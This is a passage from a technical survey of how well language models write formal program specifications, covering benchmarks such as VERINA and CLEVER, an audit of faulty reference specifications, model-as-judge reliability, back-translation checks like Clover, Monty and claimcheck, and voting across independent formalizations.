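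One task is to remove the element at position k from an array, where the reference precondition is that k is less than the array's size. For an array of five elements, if a model writes "less than the size minus one", it wrongly excludes position 4, and if it writes "less than the size plus one", it allows position 5, which doesn't exist.

VERINA's evaluator first asks a language model to prove each condition in Lean. If that fails, it checks the condition on the task's tests, typically 5 with right outputs and 12 with invalid inputs or wrong outputs. The prover rarely produces a verdict, so most verdicts come from these tests, which are far fewer than those in Verus-SpecBench.

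In the original VERINA evaluation, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 52.3% of its specifications passing in one attempt. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored 59.0% on VERINA in one attempt in the VeriSpecGen experiments, and 86.6% with VeriSpecGen's tests and repairs.

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, set a stricter test. They wrote Lean specifications for 161 of the original HumanEval problems and kept them hidden while the model wrote its own. The model then had to prove that the two were equivalent. If A is the reference specification and B the generated one, it had to prove that

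for every program f: (for all x: A(f, x)) ⇔ (for all x: B(f, x)).

A generated specification is equivalent to the reference if exactly the same programs satisfy both. In the simplest task, adding two integers, the reference requires that result − x − y = 0, and one model wrote that the result equals x + y. A few lines of algebra prove these equivalent. Most tasks need much longer proofs, and no method in the original study certified more than 3 of the 161 specifications within the limit of ten minutes per task. Between 71% and 87% of the specifications compiled, so many more may have been faithful but unproved.

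Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Claude did best, but over three rounds with different prompts it proved its specification equivalent to the reference on only 67 tasks (41.6%). Finding proofs was no longer the main obstacle. In Claude's first round, only 4 tasks ran out of time. Far more often, the agent reported that the two specifications weren't equivalent, and in 66 cases it reported that the reference was at fault.

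The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. They had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's work. Automated tests in the LeetProof study had flagged only 18 of the tasks as defective.

In 21 of the faulty references, the creators had misinterpreted the description. The most common mistake in expressing the meaning in Lean, found in fifteen references, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a specification for the sorted-list search requires that the list is sorted and the result is correct. If the list is unsorted, no result satisfies this, so no program can meet the specification. The intended version, "if the list is sorted, then the result is correct", lets the program do anything with an unsorted list. Twelve references had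 errors in how Lean groups logical symbols. For example, Lean reads `P ∧ Q → R` as "if P and Q, then R". If the author meant "P, and if Q then R", the specification no longer requires P to hold.

Faulty references can make scores too low or too high. They usually cause a faithful answer to fail, but they can also let an equivalence proof succeed vacuously. If no program satisfies A and no program satisfies B, both sides of the statement above are false for every f, so the equivalence holds even if A and B concern different tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences on tasks with faulty components.

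Verifying programs against the reference specifications exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. On 34 tasks, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met a faulty reference. This happened more often when the fault made the specification too permissive, as one would expect, since such a specification is easier to meet.

On another 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the description allowed more than one defensible reading, and Claude never wrote a specification that matched the reference. Sosso and colleagues tried to solve this problem by asking Claude for up to four specifications per task, each expressing a different reading. On the 105 tasks it attempted, Claude wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 were provably equivalent to the reference. The extra readings raised the number of successes on the 80 tasks with sound references only from 61 to 65.

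### Correct code with an incorrect specification

A model that writes a wrong specification has not necessarily misunderstood the problem. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote incorrect specifications for 245 of 581 problems, and Agarwal and colleagues tested whether it could solve these as ordinary programming tasks. They kept only the problems with one right output per input, because their tests might otherwise reject a correct program, and had results for 187 of them. The model solved 153 of the 187 (82%) in Python.

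The comparison isn't quite even. Python is far more common than Verus in the text that models learn from, and 54 of the 245 incorrect specifications didn't compile. Most of them did, though, so unfamiliar notation can't explain the whole gap. The tasks also differ, because a program only needs to produce the right output for valid inputs, while a specification must also reject invalid inputs and every wrong output.

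VERINA's results also suggest that writing code and writing specifications are fairly separate skills. With one attempt per task, o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%. In a combined test, it got both right on 41.2%, close to the roughly 38% expected if the two were independent. A correct program therefore seems to be only weak evidence that the same model can specify the task.

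Ye and colleagues also tried giving the models the reference program while they wrote VERINA specifications, but this made little difference and sometimes lowered the scores. Giving the models the reference specification while they wrote code helped consistently. Ye and colleagues suspect that a program's details either distract a model or lead it to write an overly restrictive specification. Endres and colleagues found a similarly small effect for postconditions in Python.

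### How reliable is a model as a judge?

An easy way to score a specification is to ask a language model whether it matches the requirement. Agarwal and colleagues measured how well this works by having GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own Verus specifications. It received the problem statement, a few tests and the specification. They compared its verdicts with those of the full set of tests, for the 527 specifications that compiled:

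| | Passed all tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 310 | 49 |
| Judged incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge accepted 49 (25.7%) of the 191 faulty specifications, all of which had failed on at least one concrete example. It also rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that passed the tests, although some of these may contain faults that the tests missed.

Such a judge is still useful as a filter. Of all the specifications, 36% were faulty, compared with about 14% of those it approved. But that is still a high error rate for specifications that are supposed to settle whether code is correct. A different model might do better, since one that judges its own work may repeat the misreading that produced it, but the experiment didn't test this.

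These error rates matter for the most optimistic figures in the CLEVER audit. Sosso and colleagues also counted a specification as "valid" if the agent concluded, while attempting the equivalence proof, that it was an admissible reading of the description. By this measure, Claude produced a valid specification for 98.8% of all tasks over its three rounds. The researchers inspected Claude's work and found its arguments reliable, but validity remains the agent's own judgement. The table compares it with proof on the 80 tasks with sound references, over two rounds for each model:

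| Model | Proved equivalent | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 (76.3%) | 77 (96.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 (72.5%) | 73 (91.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44 (55.0%) | 63 (78.8%) |

The proofs give a fairly secure lower bound. The other specifications in the right-hand column differ from the reference in ways the agent considered defensible. Some probably express a legitimate second reading, and others may be faults the agent wrongly accepted. The 25.7% can't simply be applied as a correction, because the CLEVER audit and Verus-SpecBench used different tasks and different questions for the judge.

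### The faults that recur

A common mistake is to replace a condition with a weaker one that is easier to write. One Codeforces problem asks for all the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs whose members share no factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that at least one number in each pair be odd. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. For the range from 3 to 6, the specification accepts the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 5), although 3 and 6 share the factor 3. The postcondition that accepts any prime factor instead of the largest has a similar fault.

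Models also leave out the requirement that an answer be the best one. In another problem, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle, with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. For sticks of lengths 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, the possible rectangles are:

| Sides | P²/S |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 36 ÷ 2 = 18 |
| 2 and 8 | 400 ÷ 16 = 25 |
| 1 and 8 | 324 ÷ 8 = 40.5 |

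Only the first is correct. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that checks whether the sticks form a rectangle but not whether a better one exists, so it accepts all three. Kimi K2.6 required only two pairs of equal numbers, which need not be lengths of available sticks. Ruling out a better rectangle requires comparing the answer with every other possible answer, which usually takes another quantifier.

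Preconditions often omit a guarantee about the input as a whole. In the stick problem, the input is guaranteed to allow some rectangle, but Kimi's precondition left this out. In a problem about n rectangles, at least n − 1 of them are guaranteed to share a point, but Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex only checked the coordinates of each rectangle separately. A correct program would be impossible to verify with their preconditions, because the proof would need the missing guarantee.

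Needless complexity can make a specification too restrictive. For one geometry problem, Gemini wrote an elaborate postcondition about unions of intervals that rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the same problem by describing the region one column at a time.

The CLEVER audit suggests that people and models tend to make different mistakes. Of the 80 faulty human-written references, 48 contained errors in expressing the idea in Lean, such as using "and" instead of "if". Claude's errors were almost all errors of meaning, mostly missing constraints. When its specification differed from a sound reference without being faulty, the difference was most often at the edge of the input domain, such as whether to restrict what the program does with an input that the description never mentions.

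### Why the scores can't be ranked

The four benchmarks count different things as success:

| Benchmark | Language and tasks | What a specification must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Contract | Python, 164 | Show no failure on the reference program in 60 seconds, and reject every mutant | GPT-5, 32% to 39.5% |
| Verus-SpecBench | Verus, 581 | Give the right verdict on every test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.8% |
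| VERINA | Lean, 189 | Agree with the reference by proof or on tests | Claude Opus 4.5 with VeriSpecGen, 86.6% |
| CLEVER | Lean, 161 | Be provably equivalent to the reference | Claude Opus 4.6, 41.6% |

More tests tend to lower a model's score, because a single failure fails the task. Agarwal and colleagues calculated scores with fewer tests and found that every model scored higher. Scores fell steeply over the first few tests and levelled off after roughly 25 to 50 of each kind. VERINA typically has 17 tests per task in total, so some of the specifications that pass it would probably fail with more tests.

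The models also had different amounts of help. In NL2Contract they answered a single prompt with no chance to revise, while the agents in Verus-SpecBench could run the verifier and read its documentation. The requirements also vary in detail. VERINA's creators rewrote short descriptions to make them more precise, and Codeforces statements give the permitted range of every input, while a typical HumanEval docstring leaves more unstated.

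The same model's score can vary widely with the benchmark, the tasks included and the grading method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1% on Verus-SpecBench. In one round on CLEVER, it scored 36.6% on all tasks when graded by proof of equivalence, and 72.5% when tasks with faulty references or helper definitions were excluded. When the model judged validity itself, it scored 91.3% on all tasks.

Even the ranking of the models varies from test to test. Claude finished behind GPT-5.3-Codex on Verus-SpecBench, but in the first round on CLEVER it beat the newer GPT-5.4, with 59 proofs of equivalence to 49. In the second round, which used more detailed instructions, both had 56. These results come from models released by spring 2026, and newer models have probably improved on them. But if half of a benchmark's reference specifications are faulty, a better model can't score much higher without reproducing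 the faults.

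## Does translating a specification back into English expose its errors?

Someone who receives a contract from a language model often has no reference specification and few tests, and may not be able to read Dafny or Lean, but can still compare two English descriptions. In back-translation, a model that has not seen the requirement describes the contract in English, and a person or another model compares that description with the requirement.

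Suppose the sorted-list search is required to return the leftmost position of k, but the contract allows any position that holds k. An accurate English description of the contract would be "Given a list in ascending order, the method returns a position at which k occurs, or -1 if k does not occur." Even a reader who has never seen a quantifier can notice that the word "leftmost" is missing.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give an example in Dafny. A method called `remove_front` should return an array without its front element. The precondition is that the array `a` isn't empty, and the postcondition describes the result `c` in a line equivalent to this one:

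```
ensures c[..] == a[..a.Length - 1]
```

The slice `a[..a.Length - 1]` contains every element of `a` except the last, and a model given only the contract described the result that way. A second model compared this description with the requirement and found that the contract removes an element from the wrong end.

A simpler check is to show one model both the requirement and the contract and ask whether they match. GPT-5.3-Codex did this with its own Verus specifications and accepted about a quarter of the faulty ones. Amster and colleagues argue that seeing the requirement biases the model, because a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the contract to describe sorting. *FMC* (2025), which describes a system for translating competition problems into Lean, also supports back-translation, on the grounds that models are better at translating Lean into English than English into Lean.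 If so, translating a specification back into English should introduce fewer errors than formalizing the requirement does.

### Clover's six checks

An early system of this kind was Clover, which Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, built with GPT-4 and Dafny. It takes a program, its docstring and its contract, and checks each pair in both directions. In five of the six checks, GPT-4 tries to reconstruct one of the three from another:

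| Starting point | What GPT-4 writes | How Clover checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and contract | Nothing | Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the contract |
| Contract | New code | Runs it and the original on five inputs |
| Contract | New docstring | GPT-4 compares it with the original |
| Docstring | New contract | Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the original |
| Docstring | New code | Runs it and the original on five inputs |
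| Code | New docstring | GPT-4 compares it with the original |

Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks. Sun and colleagues wrote 60 short textbook programs and made four faulty versions of each that Dafny could still verify. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt per check, and 52 when a check could pass on any of ten attempts. It accepted none of the 240 faulty versions either way.

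They also ran Clover on 50 Dafny programs from another research group, and it could handle 33 of them. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine. Six of the nine had real faults, such as a docstring that contradicted the precondition. In a smaller trial with Verus, Clover accepted up to 36 of 41 correct programs, but that trial included no faulty ones.

Back-translation contributed less to these results than the totals suggest. The check that turns the contract into a docstring accepted all 60 correct programs, but it rejected only 24 of the 60 with weakened contracts. With ten attempts per program it rejected only 13, because a program passed if any one attempt accepted it. The check that writes a new contract from the docstring and uses Dafny to compare it with the original rejected all 60 weakened contracts.

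Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information as long as two docstrings didn't contradict each other. This is a serious weakness because when a contract is too permissive, its description usually leaves out part of the requirement without contradicting it.

### Monty's comparison of clauses

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that tries to catch such omissions by comparing the two texts clause by clause. It also tests each formula against the code. Monty takes a Java class and a sentence about one of its methods, and produces an assertion in a language based on JML.

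One example is `ArrayList.add`, which inserts an element into a list at a given index and moves the later elements along. The requirement is that, if the index is valid, the list holds the new element at that index after the insertion.

**Generating candidates.** A language model writes five assertions. One of them amounts to:

```
(index >= 0 && index <= \old(this.size()))
    ==> this.get(index).equals(element)
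```

`\old(this.size())` is the length of the list before the insertion. An index equal to that length is valid because inserting there adds the element at the end.

The model translates each assertion into English. For this one, it wrote that if the index is between 0 and the old size of the list, the element at that index equals the inserted element.

The model then checks whether every clause of the requirement has a counterpart in the description, and vice versa. The postcondition is probably too permissive if the description lacks a guarantee that the requirement contains, and may be too restrictive if the description adds one. The model gives a score from -1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect match. Monty averages eight such scores and discards candidates whose average is below 0.6.

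The candidate above scored a perfect 1.0. Another candidate required the index to be strictly less than the old size, which excludes insertion at the end of the list. It scored 0.525, so Monty discarded it.

**Testing them.** Monty uses Randoop, a tool that generates random tests for Java, to call the method on many inputs and evaluate each assertion. This exposes a fault in the candidate with the perfect score. An `ArrayList` can contain null, and after somebody inserts null, `this.get(index)` returns null. Calling `.equals` on null raises an exception, so the assertion crashes although the method worked correctly. A safe version treats null separately:

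```
(index >= 0 && index <= \old(this.size()))
    ==> ((element == null && this.get(index) == null)
         || (element != null && element.equals(this.get(index))))
```

Comparing the clauses could not have found this fault. The description of the unsafe version was reasonable and matched the requirement. The model translated `.equals` as "equals", which removed the difference between the two versions.

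A developer may write an assertion to find a bug, so the intended assertion may be false of the code. Monty therefore keeps both the highest-scoring candidate that passes the tests and the highest-scoring one that fails them. Here these are the safe and unsafe versions. Randoop then looks for a case in which they differ, such as inserting null, and Monty asks the user whether the intended assertion holds in that case.

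In the experiments, a program that had the reference assertion answered the questions in place of users. The questions were rare. With GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, Monty had a choice between two candidates, at least one of them correct, in only 15 of 541 tasks, and it picked a correct one in 13. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, it picked a correct one in 13 of 16 such tasks. These are too few cases to show how useful the questions are, and real users would sometimes give wrong answers.

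### What Monty gained by withholding answers

The 541 tasks cover 22 Java classes, mostly data structures such as lists and sets. In the main set of 416, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requirements by describing reference assertions. These requirements are therefore back-translations, and are probably more regular than those developers write. One of the researchers wrote another 39 by hand. The remaining 86 tasks contain either buggy code or deliberately incorrect assertions that the model was meant to formalize as stated.

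The table compares the model's first candidate with Monty's final answers. An answer counted as correct if random tests found no disagreement with the reference. Recall is the share of tasks for which Monty returned a correct answer, counting only tasks with at least one correct candidate.

| Tasks | Model | First candidate correct | Monty's answers correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | Qwen2.5-Coder | 312 of 416 (75.0%) | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 93.2% |
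| Main set | GPT-oss | 355 of 416 (85.3%) | 373 of 402 (92.8%) | 97.6% |
| Handwritten | Qwen2.5-Coder | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 23 of 27 (85.2%) | 85.2% |
| Handwritten | GPT-oss | 29 of 39 (74.4%) | 33 of 38 (86.8%) | 97.1% |
| Incorrect assertions | Qwen2.5-Coder | 11 of 66 (16.7%) | 5 of 22 (22.7%) | 26.3% |
| Incorrect assertions | GPT-oss | 36 of 66 (54.5%) | 38 of 62 (61.3%) | 82.6% |

With Qwen2.5-Coder, precision rose from 75% to 91.6% on the main set, mostly because Monty returned no answer for 72 tasks. Correct answers increased by only three, while wrong ones fell from 104 to 29. On the handwritten tasks, precision rose from 64% to 85%, but correct answers fell by two. These results are better for a user who would rather have no assertion than a wrong one.

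Monty did worst on the incorrect assertions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias towards assertions that look valid. This matters for finding bugs, because a contract exposes a bug only if the code violates it.

Stronger models left less room for improvement. On a subset of 96 tasks, the first candidate from Claude Opus 4.8 was already correct 90.6% of the time, and 92.6% of Monty's answers were correct. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 88.5% and 95.6%.

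Liu and colleagues also tested the comparison of texts by itself, against several alternatives. They measured how well each method's scores ranked correct candidates above incorrect ones. A value of 0.5 means that the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking:

| Method | All tasks | Handwritten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of requirement and formula | 0.622 | 0.559 |
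| Back-translation with one overall comparison | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| Back-translation, asking whether each text implies the other | 0.608 | 0.737 |
| Back-translation with clauses, no information about the code | 0.618 | 0.636 |
| Back-translation with clauses and information about the code (Monty) | 0.659 | 0.664 |

Back-translation alone was no better than asking the model directly. Monty's combination of clauses and context did better, but its overall result of 0.659 is still a weak signal, and its 0.510 on the tasks with buggy code is barely above chance. On the main set, 79.9% of all Qwen2.5-Coder candidates that scored at least 0.6 were correct. The rest of the improvement to 91.6% must have come from Monty's other steps, such as testing the candidates and choosing among them.

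### How a wrong formula survives the round trip

The English description of a contract can be as vague as the original requirement. Lahiri's "remove duplicates" request could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or removing repeated numbers altogether. If the contract requires keeping one copy, the description "the list without its duplicates" still fits both readings. A more exact description, such as "the list with one copy of each number", would alert a user who wanted the repeated numbers gone. A model that compares the description with the request would probably still accept it, because the request allows that reading and the model has no information about which one the user intended.

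Monty's instructions therefore require the sentence to include every condition, bound and special case, even if it becomes long. This helps only with details that appear in the formula. The unsafe assertion for `ArrayList.add` doesn't refer to null, so there is nothing about null to describe.

The model that writes the description can also correct a faulty formula by guessing its purpose. One of the five candidates for `ArrayList.add` had an extra parenthesis and didn't compile, yet it also scored 1.0, presumably because the model described what the formula was meant to express. A compiler catches that mistake, but a model could also overlook a misplaced parenthesis that changes the formula's meaning and still compiles.

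Even when the requirement is hidden, names in the contract can hint at its purpose. In Amster and colleagues' example, the contract the model described contains the name `remove_front`, and a careless reader might have reported that the method removes the front element. The model didn't make this mistake, but replacing such names with neutral ones would be a sensible precaution.

The same misunderstanding can also affect both translations. Suppose a model makes the grouping mistake found in some of CLEVER's references and reads Lean's `P ∧ Q → R` as "P, and if Q then R". Given a requirement with that meaning, the model will write the wrong formula and then translate it back into the right English, so the two texts will agree because the mistakes cancel out. Averaging several scores from the same model doesn't help, because the model would repeat the misunderstanding each time.

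In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a text into a formula, describe the formula in English, and translate the description into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. This avoids comparing English texts, where a lenient judge could overlook a missing condition.

But the solver compares the second formula with the first, not with the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that a list is sorted and not empty, and the first formula leaves out "not empty". An accurate English description of that formula leaves it out too, and so does the second formula, which is based on the description. The solver correctly reports that the two formulas are equivalent, although both are wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A finding that the formulas differ is also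 inconclusive, because a faulty description can make the second formula differ from a first formula that was right.

They tried the method on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, repairing translations when the formulas disagreed. To check the results, they had a small language model compare each rule with its description. It judged the description unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of those whose formulas didn't. Agreement was therefore some evidence of faithfulness, though the small model makes mistakes too. They don't claim that the results carry over to code.

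### Does hiding the requirement help?

Amster and colleagues tested the main idea behind back-translation on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications. The Dafny pairs come mostly from Clover's programs and their faulty versions. The others are competition mathematics problems in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third of all the specifications are rewrites that keep the original meaning, such as two `ensures` clauses merged into one. Without these, a judge could score well just by noticing which specifications were edited.

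In their tool, claimcheck, Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the specification, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the description with the requirement without seeing the formula. They compared this with a single call in which Sonnet sees the requirement and the formula. Because claimcheck's instructions list harmless rewrites and common faults, they also tried the single call with the same list. The score is the average of two percentages, the faithful specifications accepted and the faulty ones rejected:

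| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Single call with the list | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

When Haiku could see the requirement, claimcheck rejected between 6.0 and 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications. We would expect this if a model that knows the requirement tends to repeat it in the description.

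Showing Sonnet the formula as well as the description also lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, because Sonnet rejected more of the faithful specifications.

However, most of claimcheck's advantage over the better single call came from accepting more faithful specifications, not from finding more errors. On Dafny, claimcheck rejected 94.5% of faulty specifications, compared with 92.3% for the single call. On Lean, it rejected 88.4%, compared with 95.9%. The Lean set contains many small changes, such as a different number or `<` in place of `≤`, and an English description may omit some of these, although Amster and colleagues didn't test this explanation. On Isabelle and Rocq, claimcheck's share was lower by up to 3.3 points. A user who cares mainly about catching errors might therefore prefer the single call for Lean and put up with more false alarms.

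The Dafny result suggests that comparing texts works better now than it did in Clover. In Clover's version of this check, GPT-4 rejected between 40% and 70% of the faulty programs in each class with one attempt. The two tests differ, partly because Amster and colleagues left out the programs in which Sun and colleagues had weakened the contract and the docstring together. In those programs, the contract may match its docstring even though both fall short of what the program should do, so comparing the two texts can't reveal the fault.

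The benefit also depends on the model that makes the comparison. With GPT-5.6 Luna, claimcheck scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher than the plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 92.2 to 95.6 in a single call with the list, and claimcheck came within a point of that on every language. These runs used the version of claimcheck that shows the formula to the judge, so the better version might have kept some advantage. When Gemini also wrote the descriptions, scores changed by at most 1.1 points, so using one model for both steps showed little sign of harm.

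Most of the faults in this study came from simple rules. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty specifications were just the negation of the right statement, as were 83% in Rocq, and a negation is easy to notice in English. Real mistakes by models may be harder to detect. *Mathesis* (2025) compared two checks on Lean statements that models had written, using DeepSeek-V3 throughout. A direct judge had an F1 score of 0.85, and back-translation only 0.65. F1 combines the share of accepted statements that are right with the share of right statements that are accepted. It gives no credit for rejecting wrong statements, so it favors a lenient judge. The direct judge accepted every right statement, but more than a quarter of the statements it accepted were wrong.

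Some recent Lean projects combine back-translation with another check. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of theorems from a textbook, also has a judge compare each Lean statement directly with the original text to decide whether the two imply each other. *AIProver* (2026) adds a comparison with a trusted formalization.

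## Does agreement between separate formalizations show that they are right?

Another method has the model formalize the requirement many times from scratch, whereas a round trip compares a formula with another derived from it. A solver compares the formulas in pairs and groups the equivalent ones, so that `x > 0` and `0 < x` count as the same answer. The method then selects the answer with the largest group. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, scored formalizations of mathematical statements by the size of such groups.

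Voting works well if the model's mistakes are scattered. If 5 of 30 formulas are right and the other 25 are each wrong in a different way, the right formula wins with 5 votes.

### A wrong formula that wins the vote

The formula that accepts -1 for every list, used earlier to compare definitions of soundness, comes from task 135 in HumanEval. The task asks for the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is no such index. Call such an index a descent, and let r be the program's answer for the list a. Two definitions are useful:

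descent(i): 1 ≤ i < |a| and a[i] < a[i−1]

noneAfter(r): for all i: descent(i) ⇒ i ≤ r

One way to write the right postcondition is

(r = −1 ∨ descent(r)) ∧ noneAfter(r).

Dai and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Flash formalize this task 30 times. Five of its formulas were equivalent to the right one, but eight were equivalent to

r = −1 ∨ (descent(r) ∧ noneAfter(r)).

The two formulas have the same three parts and differ only in how they group them. Every descent has an index of at least 1, so noneAfter(−1) is true only if the list has no descent. The right formula requires noneAfter to hold for every answer, but the wrong one doesn't require it for −1, so it accepts −1 for any list.

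Voting selects the wrong formula by eight votes to five. A program that searches the list backwards but stops before checking index 1 would then pass the check, even though it wrongly returns -1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3.

Taking more samples doesn't help. If the model really produces the two formulas at rates of 8 in 30 and 5 in 30, the wrong one leads by about 300 votes after 3,000 samples. A vote can also end without a winner. *Safe Autoformalization* examined 152 statements whose formalizations disagreed, and in 33 of them two or more groups tied for first place. (*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) proposes entailment graphs instead, which arrange the candidates by which ones imply which.)

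### Correlated errors

Errors are correlated when two sources make the same mistake more often than chance would predict. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch decision program from one specification, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

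In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed an initial test, 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

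Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the 387 average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which any two sound programs can outvote. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Mixing programming languages raised it only from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts from 41% to 44%.

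It is unclear whether better models will reduce the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) studied answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies measured different things, since programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs.

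The same effect occurs in specifications. Dai and colleagues collected formulas for HumanEval+ tasks. When two formulas for the same task were both wrong, they were equivalent about 25% of the time.

### When a match is informative

A little probability shows what a second source of formulas needs to contribute. Let p_k be the share of formulas from one source that fall into group k, q_k the corresponding share from another source, and R the group of right formulas. If the sources are independent, the probability that a matching pair is right is

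p_R q_R ÷ Σ_k p_k q_k.

For task 135, counting only the two groups above, if both formulas being compared come from the same source, right and wrong matches occur in the ratio 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, so a match is right 28% of the time. If one formula instead came from a second source that also produced the right formula 5 times in 30 but made different mistakes, producing this wrong formula only once, the ratio would be 5 × 5 to 8 × 1. A match would then be right 76% of the time, even though the second source is no better at finding the right formula.

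In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to make agreement between programs more trustworthy by having the model also solve a changed version of the problem. For example, the model might write one program that solves the original problem and another that works backwards from the output to the possible inputs. The paper proves that, with a suitable change, a match between the two programs is more trustworthy than a match between two ordinary solutions, assuming the model doesn't fully recognize the changed problem as the same one.

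The 2025 paper also explains why a match between a program and a postcondition can be weak evidence. In one problem, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time, and its most common wrong program appeared 23% of the time. The postcondition it wrote in 73% of attempts accepted both programs. Requiring two formulas to be equivalent leaves less room for accidental matches, because a permissive postcondition can accept many wrong programs but is equivalent only to formulas with the same meaning.

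### Writing the requirement in two languages

In their 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues leave the requirement unchanged and vary the language in which the model formalizes it. They call a suitable pair of languages "contrapuntal", after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten formulas in ordinary logic, called seeds. Some or all of them may be wrong.
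2. An algorithm cuts the seeds into fragments and uses these as the constructs of two small languages made for this one task.
3. The model formalizes the requirement ten times in each language.
4. The constructs are abbreviations, so a program can expand them into ordinary logic. A solver then compares the formulas across the two languages, and the method accepts any formula that is provably equivalent to one from the other language.

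Here is a hand-made pair of languages for task 135, extending an illustration in the paper. The seeds are the right formula and the common wrong one. X and Y are placeholders for other constructs.

```
Language 1                        Language 2
A(X) = r == -1 || X               H(X)    = r == -1 || X
B(X) = descent(r) && X            J(X, Y) = X && Y
C    = noneAfter(r)               K       = descent(r)
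D    = r == -1 || descent(r)      M       = noneAfter(r)
E(X) = X && noneAfter(r)
```

| Formula | In language 1 | In language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A(B(C)) | H(J(K, M)) |
| Right | E(D) | J(H(K), M) |

Each expression has a syntax tree, a diagram of how its constructs are nested. The wrong formula's tree is a chain of three constructs in language 1, but in language 2 it has four constructs and branches at J.

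The languages must satisfy two conditions. Let W₁(ψ) be the set of ways to write a seed ψ in language 1, and W₂(ψ) the same for language 2. For every seed ψ:

- **Both languages can express it.** W₁(ψ) ≠ ∅ and W₂(ψ) ≠ ∅.
- **The structures differ.** No tree in W₁(ψ) turns into a tree in W₂(ψ) when somebody renames its constructs one for one.

Without the first condition, one language might be unable to express the right formula, so no correct match could occur. Without the second, the languages might differ only in vocabulary, so the model could write the same formula twice in different words, and the method would amount to voting.

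In the example, a model working in language 2 can get the wrong formula just by nesting H and J in the wrong order. It can't make that mistake in language 1, where the right and wrong formulas have no constructs in common. Language 2 also shows how a wrong seed can be useful, since all four of its constructs are fragments of the wrong formula but together they can express the right one.

Ideally, the conditions would apply to the right formalizations of the requirement, but no algorithm can identify those, so the conditions apply to the seeds instead. The algorithm adds one seed at a time and uses the solver Z3 to look for two ways to cut it that give trees of different shapes. Requiring different shapes is stricter than the second condition, because two trees can have the same shape without being renamings of each other. New constructs sometimes combine with old ones to give an earlier seed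 the same shape in both languages, so the algorithm rechecks all the earlier seeds and tries other cuts if necessary. It may fail to find a pair even when one exists.

### Fewer specifications, and fewer wrong ones

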